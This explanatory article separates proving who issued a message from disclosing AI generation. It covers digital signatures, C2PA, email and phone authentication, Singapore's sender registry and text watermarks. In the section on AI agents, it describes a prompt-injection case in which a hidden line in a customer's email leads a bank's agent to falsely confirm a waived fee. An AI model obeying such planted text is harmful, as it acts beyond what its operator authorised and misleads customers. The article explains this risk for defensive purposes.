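# Proving who issued a message and disclosing whether AI generated it

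## The two claims and why neither implies the other

A text message sent in the name of a tax office raises two separate questions: who issued it, and whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Proving who issued a message is called authentication, and telling people about a model's part in writing it is called AI disclosure. Neither answer implies the other, because the tax office may use a model to draft a real message and a fraudster may type a fake one by hand. News reports, software and laws often treat the two as one subject because both concern where a message came from.

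Here, a *message* is any text, call, image, audio or video that someone sends or publishes as coming from a particular person or institution. The *issuer* is the person or institution that sends or publishes the message and is responsible for it. An *origin claim* is the statement that a named issuer issued the message. A *generation claim* is the statement that a model did, or did not, produce all or part of it. The issuer need not have created the message. Tax offices, for example, have long been responsible for letters they sent that contractors drafted and mail-merge software assembled.

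The usual tool for proving an origin claim is a *digital signature*, a value that the issuer computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone can check the value with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed. A signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed the message. A *certificate*, a signed document that ties a public key to a named holder, supplies the name. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft paper on authenticating media, separates these steps. An intact signature shows that nobody has altered the file since signing. Provenance, as the paper uses the word, requires tying the signer to an identity that the reader already knows and trusts.

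Generation claims rely on different tools. A *watermark* is a hidden signal that a detector can read, and the AI system usually adds it while generating the content. An *AI label* is a notice to people that AI made or changed what they are seeing or hearing. Neither tool identifies a tax office as the issuer. At best, a watermark points to the model provider, the company whose AI system generated the content, and that company's customers can include both tax offices and fraudsters.

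### The four combinations

A message's issuer can be genuine or fake, and its text can be written by a human or by AI, which gives four kinds of message. In the simplest case, an official writes a reminder about a filing deadline and the tax office sends it, so the issuer is genuine and the text is human-written. If the official instead asks a model for a draft, reads and approves it, and sends it from the same number, the issuer is still genuine but the text is AI-written.

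Messages of this kind are probably common, although nobody can count them well. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) cites an estimate by Gillham that AI generated 10.86% of the articles on the blogs of 246 Fortune 500 companies. The paper also reports that detectors struggle to tell an article that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model lightly polished, which is a reason to distrust the figure. That doubt applies only to whether AI generated the articles, since the companies published them either way.

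An impostor, too, can type a fake refund notice or have a model write it. The tests in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) include both conventional phishing emails and ones generated with ChatGPT and Llama. A filter that flagged only AI-generated text would miss phishing emails written by people.

*GuardPhish* (2026), a study of how to keep open-source language models from producing phishing, shows how little AI authorship has to do with fraud. Its rules tell a classifier how to judge requests to a model. The model would write the text for any request it complied with, so AI authorship cannot separate the acceptable requests from the rest. The rules accept requests for invoices, meeting invitations and customer support replies that come from authentic sources without impersonation or deception. They reject requests for spoofed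 email, misleading sender addresses and fake bank messages.

### Accuracy is a third question

Knowing who issued a message, or whether AI wrote it, is not enough to determine whether it is accurate. A genuine notice from the tax office can give the wrong deadline, while a fraudster can give the right one because accurate details make the link beneath them more convincing. People and models can both write correct sentences, and both make mistakes.

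Origin checks do not show whether content is true, and the people who build them acknowledge this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes a standard for signed file histories. When it released its first full specification in January 2022, Clifford Lynch noted in *C2PA Industry Specification for Content Provenance* that the specification could not ensure that a video clip records something that actually happened. A news bureau can use it to certify that it published the clip, and a viewer can use it to confirm that the copy is faithful. C2PA (2025) describes the same limit for its Content Credentials, the signed records that its standard defines. A successful check means that the record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list, but does not show whether its contents are true.

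An origin claim can still indirectly help a reader judge whether a message is true. Once readers know who issued it, they can apply their trust in the issuer to the message, which England and colleagues describe as the purpose of their system. How much this helps depends entirely on how reliable the issuer is.

Generation claims bear on accuracy in a different way, and more for pictures than for text. A photograph is evidence of an event partly because a camera was there, so a viewer who learns that a model generated the whole image loses a reason to treat it as a record. A sentence about a tax deadline doesn't rely on a camera having been present. Even for pictures the inference is limited, because a generated illustration can show something that happened and an unedited photograph can have a false caption.

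### A worked example with 1,000 messages

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when people use an AI label to look for fraud. Suppose 1,000 messages go out in a bank's name, 950 genuine and 50 fraudulent. The bank uses AI to write half of its messages, and the fraudsters use it to write four-fifths of theirs.

| | Human-written | AI-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 475 | 475 | 950 |
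| Fraudulent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 485 | 515 | 1,000 |

A perfect AI label would appear on every AI-written message and on nothing else. It would flag 515 messages, of which 40 (7.8%) are fraudulent. A customer who deleted every labeled message would lose 475 genuine messages from the bank to avoid 40 frauds. The 10 hand-typed frauds would still arrive, and they would look safer because they had no label.

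The label is weak evidence because fraudsters and the bank both use AI. Let *f* be the share of all messages that are fraudulent, *a* the share of frauds that are AI-written, and *b* the share of genuine messages that are AI-written. The probability that a labelled message is fraudulent is then

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

With *f* = 0.05, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, 7.8% of labelled messages are fraudulent, compared with 5% of all messages. If the bank used no AI (*b* = 0), every labelled message would be fraudulent, which may be what people imagine when they hear "AI-generated" as "fake". The label becomes a weaker warning as the bank uses more AI, and at *b* = 0.8 it has no value as a warning. If the bank wrote 90% of its messages with a model, the label would be weak evidence that a message was genuine, because 4.5% of labelled messages would be fraudulent, compared with 9.5% of unlabelled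 ones.

Real labels are also far from perfect, and they fail most often on fraudulent messages, where a victim would need them. Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, a critique of a 2023 White House order on AI, points out that bad actors who run open-source models will not adopt watermarking. If all 40 of the AI-written frauds came from such models, a label that relied on watermarks would flag the bank's 475 AI-written messages but none of the frauds.

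A perfect issuer check sorts the same 1,000 messages differently. It passes the 950 that the bank issued and rejects the 50 fraudulent ones, whoever or whatever wrote them. It does not show which of the 950 a model wrote. It would also be a poor detector of AI writing, because the 50 rejected messages include only 40 of the 515 that AI wrote. A customer who wants to know whether a person wrote the letter refusing a loan needs the generation claim, and the bank's signature provides that only if the bank chooses to sign a statement about it too.

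### From certifying publishers to disclosing AI

The same body of technical work now serves both claims, and its history explains much of the confusion between them. Microsoft (2021) traces its part to early 2019, when the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfakes of political leaders and asked what could be done. Microsoft's researchers came up with the idea of certifying real news. England and colleagues expected that, as generation improved, neither people nor algorithms would be able to reliably tell fake from real, so they turned to proving the source of genuine media.

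In their system, a publisher computes a cryptographic hash of a file, a short value that changes if the file does. The publisher lists the hash in a manifest, signs the manifest and registers it in a shared ledger. When someone opens the file, the browser looks up the manifest, checks that the hash matches and shows that the file came from that publisher. Long videos need a hash for every few seconds so that a player can check the stream as it arrives. The manifest's main fields cover the file's identifier, its encoding, the earlier files it derives from, its copyright notice and its hashes. None of these fields records whether an AI model made the content, so a broadcaster could sign an AI-generated illustration and it would pass every check.

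The news organisations that took up the idea were also worried about impersonation. In 2020 the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft set up Project Origin to develop it for news. The Trusted News Initiative, an alliance of publishers and technology companies, agreed at a summit to engage with the project. It also planned alerts there about content falsely presented as coming from trusted news brands (EBU, 2020). Microsoft addressed the two claims with separate products that year. In *New steps to combat disinformation*, Burt and Horvitz announced a detector that gave a percentage chance that AI had manipulated a photo or video, and a separate tool that let producers attach hashes and certificates to their content so that a reader program could show who had produced it.

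C2PA followed in February 2021, founded by Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic. It united Project Origin with the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led effort to let creators claim authorship and viewers see a file's history. AI disclosure was already a consideration, as Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) named the responsible use of synthetic media as one aim, alongside proper attribution for creators. But C2PA (2022) announced version 1.0 of the specification as a way to identify the source and history of digital content.

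The emphasis shifted towards disclosing AI generation as the companies that build generative models joined. OpenAI, Meta and Google announced in February 2024 that they would adopt the standard. Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, wrote that provenance methods had been developed "with the explicit goal" of helping people grapple with AI-generated content. The same essay compares provenance to a wax seal on an envelope, which illustrates an origin claim. Both descriptions fit the record, because AI fakes were the motive from the beginning and the first remedy was to certify publishers. In January 2026 a Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), described the early work as certifying media from trusted sources and AI disclosure as one of the "expanded use cases" that came afterwards. In July 2026 C2PA published *Use of Content Credentials to Identify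 Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide devoted to the generation claim. C2PA's announcement of the guide described a new type of statement for disclosing details of the AI model.

### One vocabulary for both claims

The word "watermark" changed its meaning as the technology moved from proving who issued a message to disclosing AI generation. In 2020 Engadget's *News outlets will digitally watermark content to limit misinformation* described Project Origin as an attempt to watermark legitimate news, so that scammers could not pass off a mocked-up headline as real. Microsoft's design did include a watermark, which the publisher could insert so that software could find the manifest again after the file had lost it. Within a few years, most people who wrote about watermarks meant a mark on the output of an AI model.

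Official texts sometimes use both senses at once. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised guidance on content authentication and watermarking "to clearly label AI-generated content". Federal agencies would use these tools to make it easy for Americans to know that communications from their government were authentic. Labelling AI content cannot achieve that, because neither a genuine notice written by an official nor a forged one written by a fraudster would carry a label. According to Fortune (2023), Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, described the aim purely in terms of origin, saying that every citizen should be able to know that a government image or video is authentic material from their government.

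The order itself, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, distinguished the two claims more carefully than the summary. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) lists authenticating content and tracking its provenance as one task and labelling synthetic content as another. It also calls for ways to establish the authenticity of government content "both synthetic and not synthetic", which covers AI-generated content that an agency issues. But its definition of watermarking conflates the claims again, describing it as embedding information in AI outputs to verify their authenticity, or the identity or characteristics of their provenance.

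Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, examined 49 bills, laws and other policy documents from the United States and the European Union and found that these also use "watermark" ambiguously, both within and between documents. Five bills used the word without defining it. A Vermont bill that did not pass defined watermarking as information that lets a consumer verify that content is authentic and also determine whether it is synthetic. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in guidance for the 2024 elections, explained AI watermarking as a way to "mark your content as verifiably originating from you", which describes an issuer's signature.

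The same study found that policy documents use "provenance" with remarkable consistency, but in a broad sense. California's AI Transparency Act, whose wording Fábrega and colleagues adopt, defines provenance data as data for verifying content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". Because of the "or", a record can qualify without naming any institution. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, an August 2026 essay by an employee of a provenance company, explains that the new Californian and European rules make it easier to trace content to the cameras, AI models and other tools that created or captured it. Tracing the text from the tax office in this way could lead to a particular model without showing whether the tax office had sent it.

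## How email, phone and text systems establish who sent a message

A tax office can prove that it sent a refund notice only by doing something that a fraudster cannot copy. Putting its name, logo or phone number on the notice proves little, because anyone can do the same. Email and phone networks use digital signatures instead, and Singapore's text-message system relies on phone companies to police who may use a sender name. Email systems confirm only a domain, phone carriers vouch only for a number, and the text-message registry only reserves a sender name, so the recipient still has to know which domain, number or name belongs to the tax office.

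### What a digital signature proves

To use a signature scheme, the tax office runs a program that generates two linked keys. It keeps one, the secret key, and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message *m*, it computes *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*) and sends *s* along with the message. Anyone who receives both can compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "valid" or "invalid".

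RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, can be illustrated with numbers far too small for real use. Suppose the tax office's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its secret key is 7. To sign the message 4, the tax office raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The recipient raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If a fraudster changes the message to 5 but leaves the signature alone, the recipient still gets 4 and rejects the message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret key. Real keys therefore use the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, which no published method can factor in a practical time.

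A fraudster can exploit this toy version by choosing the signature 2, computing 2³ = 8, and presenting 8 as a message that the tax office signed. Real schemes prevent this by signing a hash of the message instead of the message itself. The fraudster would then have to find a text whose hash is 8, and hash functions are designed to make that search infeasible.

A good signature scheme provides unforgeability. An attacker may know the public key and may have persuaded the tax office to sign thousands of messages that the attacker chose, but still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any message the office did not sign.

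The guarantee doesn't protect against a thief who copies the secret key or a fraudster who resends an old signed notice. A fraudster can also sign a fake notice with a new pair of keys, so email and phone networks each need a way to tie a public key to a name.

### Email: three checks on a domain

Suppose the tax office owns the domain tax.example and emails a refund notice to a taxpayer. The email has two sender addresses. The taxpayer sees the one in the "From" line, while mail servers use a hidden return address to report failed deliveries. Email's original design lets a sender write anything in either field.

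The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the hidden return address without using a signature. The tax office uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server delivers the notice, the taxpayer's mail provider looks up the domain in the return address and checks whether that server is on the list.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets an email provider verify which domain signed a message. When a tax office emails a taxpayer, its mail server hashes the body of the email, signs that hash together with the "From" line and other headers, and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the email. The taxpayer's provider fetches the public key from that domain's DNS entry and uses it to verify the signature. Control of the DNS entry ties the key to the domain.

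Both checks can pass on a forged email because neither compares the domain it checked with the one in the "From" line. A third standard, DMARC, requires an email to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing mail as usual, treat it as suspicious or reject it. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the policy as the owner's preference, which receivers can use when deciding how to handle the mail.

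| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax office sends a notice directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The taxpayer's old address forwards the notice unchanged | Usually fail | Pass | Pass |
| A fraudster writes tax.example in the "From" line but sends from another domain | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
| A fraudster registers and uses tax-refunds.example | Pass | Pass | Pass |
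| A thief logs in to a tax officer's account | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The two frauds at the bottom pass because the checks correctly confirm that the lookalike email came from tax-refunds.example and that the thief's email came from the tax office's server. The checks cannot detect that the taxpayer mistook one domain for another, or that a thief sent the email. Genuine mail can also fail. If a mailing list adds a footer, it changes the signed body and breaks the DKIM signature. The email may then fail DMARC, because the mailing list's server is not on the tax office's SPF list either.

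In business email compromise, criminals forge an address or take over a real account to pose as a supplier or an executive and divert a payment. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 262 such cases in the first half of the year, up from 156 a year earlier, with losses of S$57.3 million. Its figures do not separate forged addresses from stolen accounts, so they do not show how many of these emails DMARC could have stopped.

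Many domain owners have set up these checks without asking anyone to act on them. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a large study of SPF, found SPF records on 60.2% of the top million domains in a May 2023 list, and on 79.3% of those set up to receive mail. Owners of idle domains also use SPF. Of the domains with an SPF record but no mail server of their own, 53.1% authorised nobody to send mail, which makes them less useful to forgers. DKIM use is harder to measure because each domain stores its keys under labels that outsiders have to guess.

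In a 2026 snapshot that Berezin describes on RIPE Labs, the blog of Europe's internet address registry, 458,467 domains publish a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those, about 215,000, set a policy for receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the check. Berezin attributes the growth in published records to Google and Yahoo, which began requiring them from bulk senders in 2024. But the share of domains that enforce a policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the latest month. A taxpayer whose tax office publishes a record without enforcement may still receive the forgery in the third row of the table.

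DMARC became a standards-track protocol only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The new version lets a domain owner set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. The tax office can use it against a fraudster who invents an address at refunds.tax.example.

### Phone calls: a carrier vouches for a number

A caller's phone number is as easy to fake as an email's "From" line. US carriers address this with a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, explains in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The carrier that puts a call onto the internet-based phone network signs a short statement giving the calling number and a grade of A, B or C, called an attestation. The statement travels with the request that sets up the call, along with the location of the public key, which the recipient's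 carrier fetches to verify the signature. The signature is meant to prove who made the statement, not to hide its contents, although the FCC describes the process as encryption.

A certificate ties the public key to the carrier, so it bears the carrier's name even when the caller is a bank. To get a certificate, a carrier first obtains a token from an administrator, then presents it to one of 11 approved certification authorities. The receiving carrier can see from the grade how much the signing carrier claims to know about its customer.

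| Attestation | What the carrier vouches for | What it does not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number | The name on the screen, or anything the caller says |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer | The customer's right to use the number |
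| C (gateway) | It passed the call on, for example from abroad | Who the caller is, or the right to use the number |

Even an A grade is weaker evidence of who is calling than the table suggests, because the "customer" may be a reseller. The grade then reflects what the carrier knows about the reseller, while the person speaking may be the reseller's customer. The carrier also signs the call before anyone speaks, so no grade can cover what is said or show whether the voice belongs to a person or an AI model.

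Some phones show a green tick when a call has an A-level attestation. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) acknowledges that call authentication often does not let consumers "know who is calling". The name on the screen usually comes from separate databases, which commenters told the FCC are unreliable and open to manipulation. The FCC proposed requiring carriers to send a verified name whenever they tell a phone that a call received an A-level attestation. Rich Call Data, an extension of the call authentication framework, can carry a name, a logo and the reason for the call.

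Many calls arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls its customers received were signed, the highest share it has seen, and that 33.8% had an A. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures come from the hundreds of carriers that use it. But large carriers sign 86% of the traffic they exchange with each other, according to a study the FCC cites. The framework works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older part of the phone system can lose its signature. Because so many calls are unsigned, a taxpayer can infer little about fraud from a missing signature.

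An A grade is also weaker evidence than a tick implies. In the TransNexus data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, against 3.2% of all calls and 7.8% of calls with a C. That difference helps a carrier's filter, which combines the grade with other signals. But the ten carriers whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls.

Carriers grade the calls of their own paying customers, and many award the grades wrongly. The FCC quotes an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, in which more than half of the calls had an A or a B. In another company's data for the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. All of those A grades were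 false, whether by mistake or deliberately, because no customer can have a right to use an invalid number.

The FCC mostly blames vague standards. A bank might get its phone numbers from one company and place its calls through another. The company that signs the calls knows the bank but cannot tell whether the numbers are the bank's, so the standard grade would be a B. Some carriers take the customer's word and give an A, as Lingo Telecom did for 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played a deepfake of President Biden's voice. Honest callers can also get grades that are too low. A company that provides video relay calls for Deaf people told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that carriers may then block them.

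Carriers have rarely been punished. The framework's governing body told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a carrier's token on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. In May 2026, the FCC proposed writing the criteria for each grade into its rules and requiring the governing body to investigate carriers and certification authorities.

Better grading would still not solve the problem of callers misusing real numbers. TNS, a call-analytics company, points to SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and pass calls from elsewhere through ordinary mobile lines. A call sent through a SIM box comes from a genuine local number, so it involves no spoofing.

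### Text messages: a registry decides who may use a name

Text messages can show a name instead of a number, and in many countries the sender can choose any name. Phones group texts by sender name, so a fake text that uses a bank's name can appear below the bank's real ones. Singapore addresses this by having organisations register the names they use and phone companies police the names on incoming texts. The system doesn't include a signature that recipients could check.

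Singapore's SMS Sender ID Registry opened in March 2022 as a voluntary scheme and became compulsory on 31 January 2023. Phone companies now label texts from unregistered sender names "Likely-SCAM". Close to 4,000 organisations had registered by December 2023, up from 198 in October 2022, according to *Annex B* from IMDA, the regulator that runs the scheme.

Text scams fell steeply at both stages. IMDA reported a 64% drop between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and its annex gives a further 70% drop in the three months after registration became compulsory. Both figures compare one period with another, so they may also reflect other changes, such as phone companies starting to scan texts for scams inside their networks in 2022. The size and timing of the drops make it likely that the registry helped, but nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

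On 1 July 2024 Singapore's government replaced its agencies' separate sender names with one, gov.sg. Gov.sg's *What you need to know* (2024) explains that people previously had to work out which of several names belonged to which agency. A single name is much easier for recipients to check. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, reports that agencies have sent 391 million texts under it, that 84% of the public recognise it, and that nobody has sent a scam text from it. Agencies sent 43.4 million of these texts in the latest quarter, at $0.16 each, according to Open Government Products' *Postman SMS* (2026), the report card of the team that runs the service.

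The zero shows that the phone companies have kept control of the name, but it doesn't measure how many people fell for fake officials. In 2025, the first full year of gov.sg texts, reported scams by people posing as government officials more than doubled, to over 3,000, with an average loss of more than S$72,000. Goh Pei Ming, then a minister of state, gave parliament those figures in *Advancing the Whole-of-Society Effort to Fight Scams* (Goh, 2026). Over the same year, scams that began with a text fell by 65%, while those that began with a phone call fell by only 19% (MDDI, 2026).

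Some of the impersonation appeared in iMessage and Google Messages, which can deliver messages over the internet and show them next to ordinary texts. The registry covers SMS but not these internet messages. The MHA's *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's home affairs ministry, notes that people might trust an account named "gov.sg" on these apps, although agencies never use the name there. Police had already seen more than 120 cases on the two apps in which scammers posed as SingPost, the postal company, whose SMS name is registered. The police ordered both companies to block or filter accounts that imitate gov.sg or an agency's name, and to hide unknown senders' profile names or show them less prominently than their phone numbers. Goh said in February 2026 that WhatsApp would soon face similar rules.

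Singapore's total number of scam cases fell by about 27% in 2025, so at least some of the fraud seems to have stopped rather than moved to other channels, although the statistics do not track individual gangs. Cases involving fake officials have since fallen as well, from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026. The Singapore Police Force found that the scammers reached these victims mostly by phone call and WhatsApp, which SMS name registration does not cover. Fake delivery notices still arrive by iMessage, often from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters.

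Singapore is extending the single name to phone calls. Government numbers will start with a common prefix and show a recognisable caller name, and the police were due to begin a pilot on 2 November 2026. This depends on preventing fraudsters from using the prefix. Singapore's phone companies have already been blocking calls from abroad that display a fake Singapore number since December 2022. International calls showing the country's +65 code fell from around 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same period of 2023, according to IMDA.

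Scammers can still rent or borrow genuine local lines. Police disrupted more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026, and in September a member of parliament asked MDDI (2026) about fake officials who called from Singapore numbers beginning with 3. Major banks have tried a different check. When a bank phones a customer, its app shows a notification at the start of the call, so a customer who sees none has reason to hang up. Because the notification comes through the bank's own app, the check works even if the phone network has not authenticated the call.

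### Platform badges: what "verified" verifies

On social media, readers rarely see a domain or a phone number, and a badge beside the account name takes their place. Each platform decides what its badge means. The platform may have checked an identity document, confirmed that a well-known person runs the account, or only taken a payment.

Twitter used to give its blue checkmark to public figures and organisations after checking who they were. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, in 2022, the same mark became part of a paid subscription. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online platform law, partly because of the checkmark. The Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying who was behind the account, and that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation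 scams. The law forbids platforms from claiming to have verified users when they have not, though it does not require them to verify users.

A real identity check would fix that deception, but it confirms who holds the account only on the day of the check. On Carousell, a Singapore marketplace, users can verify their accounts through Singpass, the national digital identity. Goh told parliament that some people then hand those accounts to scammers for quick money. The badge then misleads buyers about who is using the account, even though the person who opened it did pass the check.

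Thieves can take over accounts without the owners' cooperation. The Singapore Police Force counted 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers used compromised WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. Most victims discovered the scam only when they asked the real owner. A badge or a familiar chat history makes a stolen account more valuable because the thief benefits from the trust the owner built up.

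### AI agents that send on an institution's behalf

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps by itself. If a bank uses one to answer customers' emails, the agent's replies leave the bank's mail server with a valid DKIM signature, so they look the same to the customer as an employee's replies. The agent also needs its own credential to access the mail system, and that credential may name any of several parties.

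*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity. A model identity, such as a hash of the model's weights, identifies the trained model, which thousands of other companies may also use. An agent identity identifies one configuration of that model, with its instructions and tools. A workload identity identifies one running process on a particular machine. Only the fourth kind, a delegated identity, can be traced to the bank. It is usually a token recording that the bank, or someone there, has authorised the agent to do certain things. A well-designed token names both the party that granted the authority and the agent using it.

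Many organisations do not make that distinction. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Others let an agent use an employee's login. The bank's records would then show the name of an employee who may never have seen the email, and an investigator could not tell the employee's messages from the agent's.

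Authority is harder to trace when an agent passes work to other agents. Each handover is supposed to narrow what the next agent may do. An agent with permission to answer customers about fees could let a helper look up a fee but not grant a refund. The OAuth standard, which many of these tokens follow, handles one handover well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain, so the last agent may hold a valid credential that nobody can trace back to the bank.

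Even a perfect chain would show only that the bank allowed the agent to send messages. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden line telling the agent to confirm that the bank has waived an overdraft fee. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the agent follows the hidden instruction and writes the confirmation. The agent's token is valid and covers replies to customers. The mail server signs the reply, and the customer's provider finds that it passes DMARC for the bank's domain. Every check works correctly, although nobody at the bank decided to waive the fee.

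The same thing can happen without an attacker. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a bank's tests of an agent last week don't show what it will write today. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The bank is still the issuer, because its systems sent the email and customers will hold it responsible. Legal liability is less settled, and Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

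The agent's credential doesn't prove that anyone approved an email, partly because the bank grants it before the email exists. For proof of approval, an employee can read the finished text and sign it with a key that the agent cannot use, and the mail server can refuse to send anything without that second signature. If the agent then changed even one figure, the signature would become invalid. This review would take up much of the time that the agent saves, so it makes most sense for messages with serious consequences, such as a refused loan. An employee who signs 300 drafts an hour has probably not read them, so those signatures would be weak evidence of approval.

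## How AI generation is marked and detected

An email's signature can show which bank sent it and, at best, which employee approved it, but not whether a model wrote the text. Separate evidence of AI use can come from a declaration by the bank or its software, or from a watermark that the model provider hides in the text. If there is neither, a program called a detector can estimate how likely it is that a model wrote the text.

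| Source of the claim | Who vouches for it | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The author, or the maker of the tool | Someone states that AI helped make the message | Nobody has stated it |
| Watermark | The model provider, which holds the key | The provider's model probably chose some of the words | The text has no readable mark from that one provider |
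| Detector's estimate | The company that built the detector | The text resembles AI writing | The text resembles human writing |

A tax office can easily add a line to a notice saying that a model drafted it, but a fraudster will leave that line out. Software can label content more consistently by attaching a signed record to every file it exports, with a field for the type of source. A screenshot or file conversion can remove that record, as OpenAI warns users of its own tools, and copying text into an email usually loses it. A watermark can survive copying because the signal is in the content itself.

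### Counting the favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with no loss to the reader. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence such choices.

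Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a watermark that is simple to analyse in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the system uses a key to select a random-looking set of "green" tokens and slightly raises the model's scores for them. The model can still pick a token outside the set when only one word will do. The set changes from token to token, so the same words don't turn up too often. A detector with the key can reconstruct the set for each position and count the green tokens.

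Let *y* be the share of tokens that would be green by chance, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *g* the number of green ones that the detector finds. A person who writes without knowing the key will use about *yT* green tokens, give or take a standard deviation of √(*y*(1 − *y*)*T*). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

*z* = (*g* − *yT*) / √(*y*(1 − *y*)*T*).

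Suppose *y* = 0.25 and the tax office sends a notice of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An unmarked notice of that length would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, *z* is 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked notices of that length would score that high.

Now suppose the tax office sends a 20-token reminder with 9 green tokens. The share of green tokens is still 45%, but *z* is only about 2.1, because chance would produce 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Around 4% of unmarked reminders of this length would contain at least 9 green tokens. For a given share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text.

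These probabilities assume that each token is drawn independently, which is only approximately true of real writing because people repeat phrases. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, therefore sets its detection thresholds by experiment. It scores 10,000 unwatermarked answers under ten keys and uses as the threshold the score that only one in 1,000 of those results exceeds.

### Why short official messages are hard to check

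A standard text message holds 160 characters, or roughly 40 tokens of English. With the same invented numbers, a watermarked text would contain 18 green tokens on average, compared with 10 in an unmarked text, for a *z* of 2.9. About one unmarked text in 215 would reach 18 by chance. If people had written all 43.4 million texts that Singapore's agencies sent in a single quarter, a detector with its threshold at 18 would wrongly flag about 200,000 of them. It would also miss more than four in ten watermarked texts, because 18 is only their average. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more watermarked texts.

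Watermarking would work less well than this on real official texts, because they leave a model little choice of words. In "Your refund of $412.60 will arrive by 14 March", the amount and the date are fixed, and an agency's lawyers may have fixed the rest. Anthropic makes the same point with the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark cannot affect the choice.

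According to OpenAI, the EU's voluntary code of practice for marking AI content does not require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens. Almost all text messages and many emails are shorter than that, so a missing watermark in a 40-token refund notice, for example, is no evidence about who or what wrote it.

### Watermarks that keep the model's odds

Raising the scores of green tokens changes the model's word choices slightly. Newer designs keep the model's probabilities the same for any single answer and change only the source of randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can later recognise the sequence.

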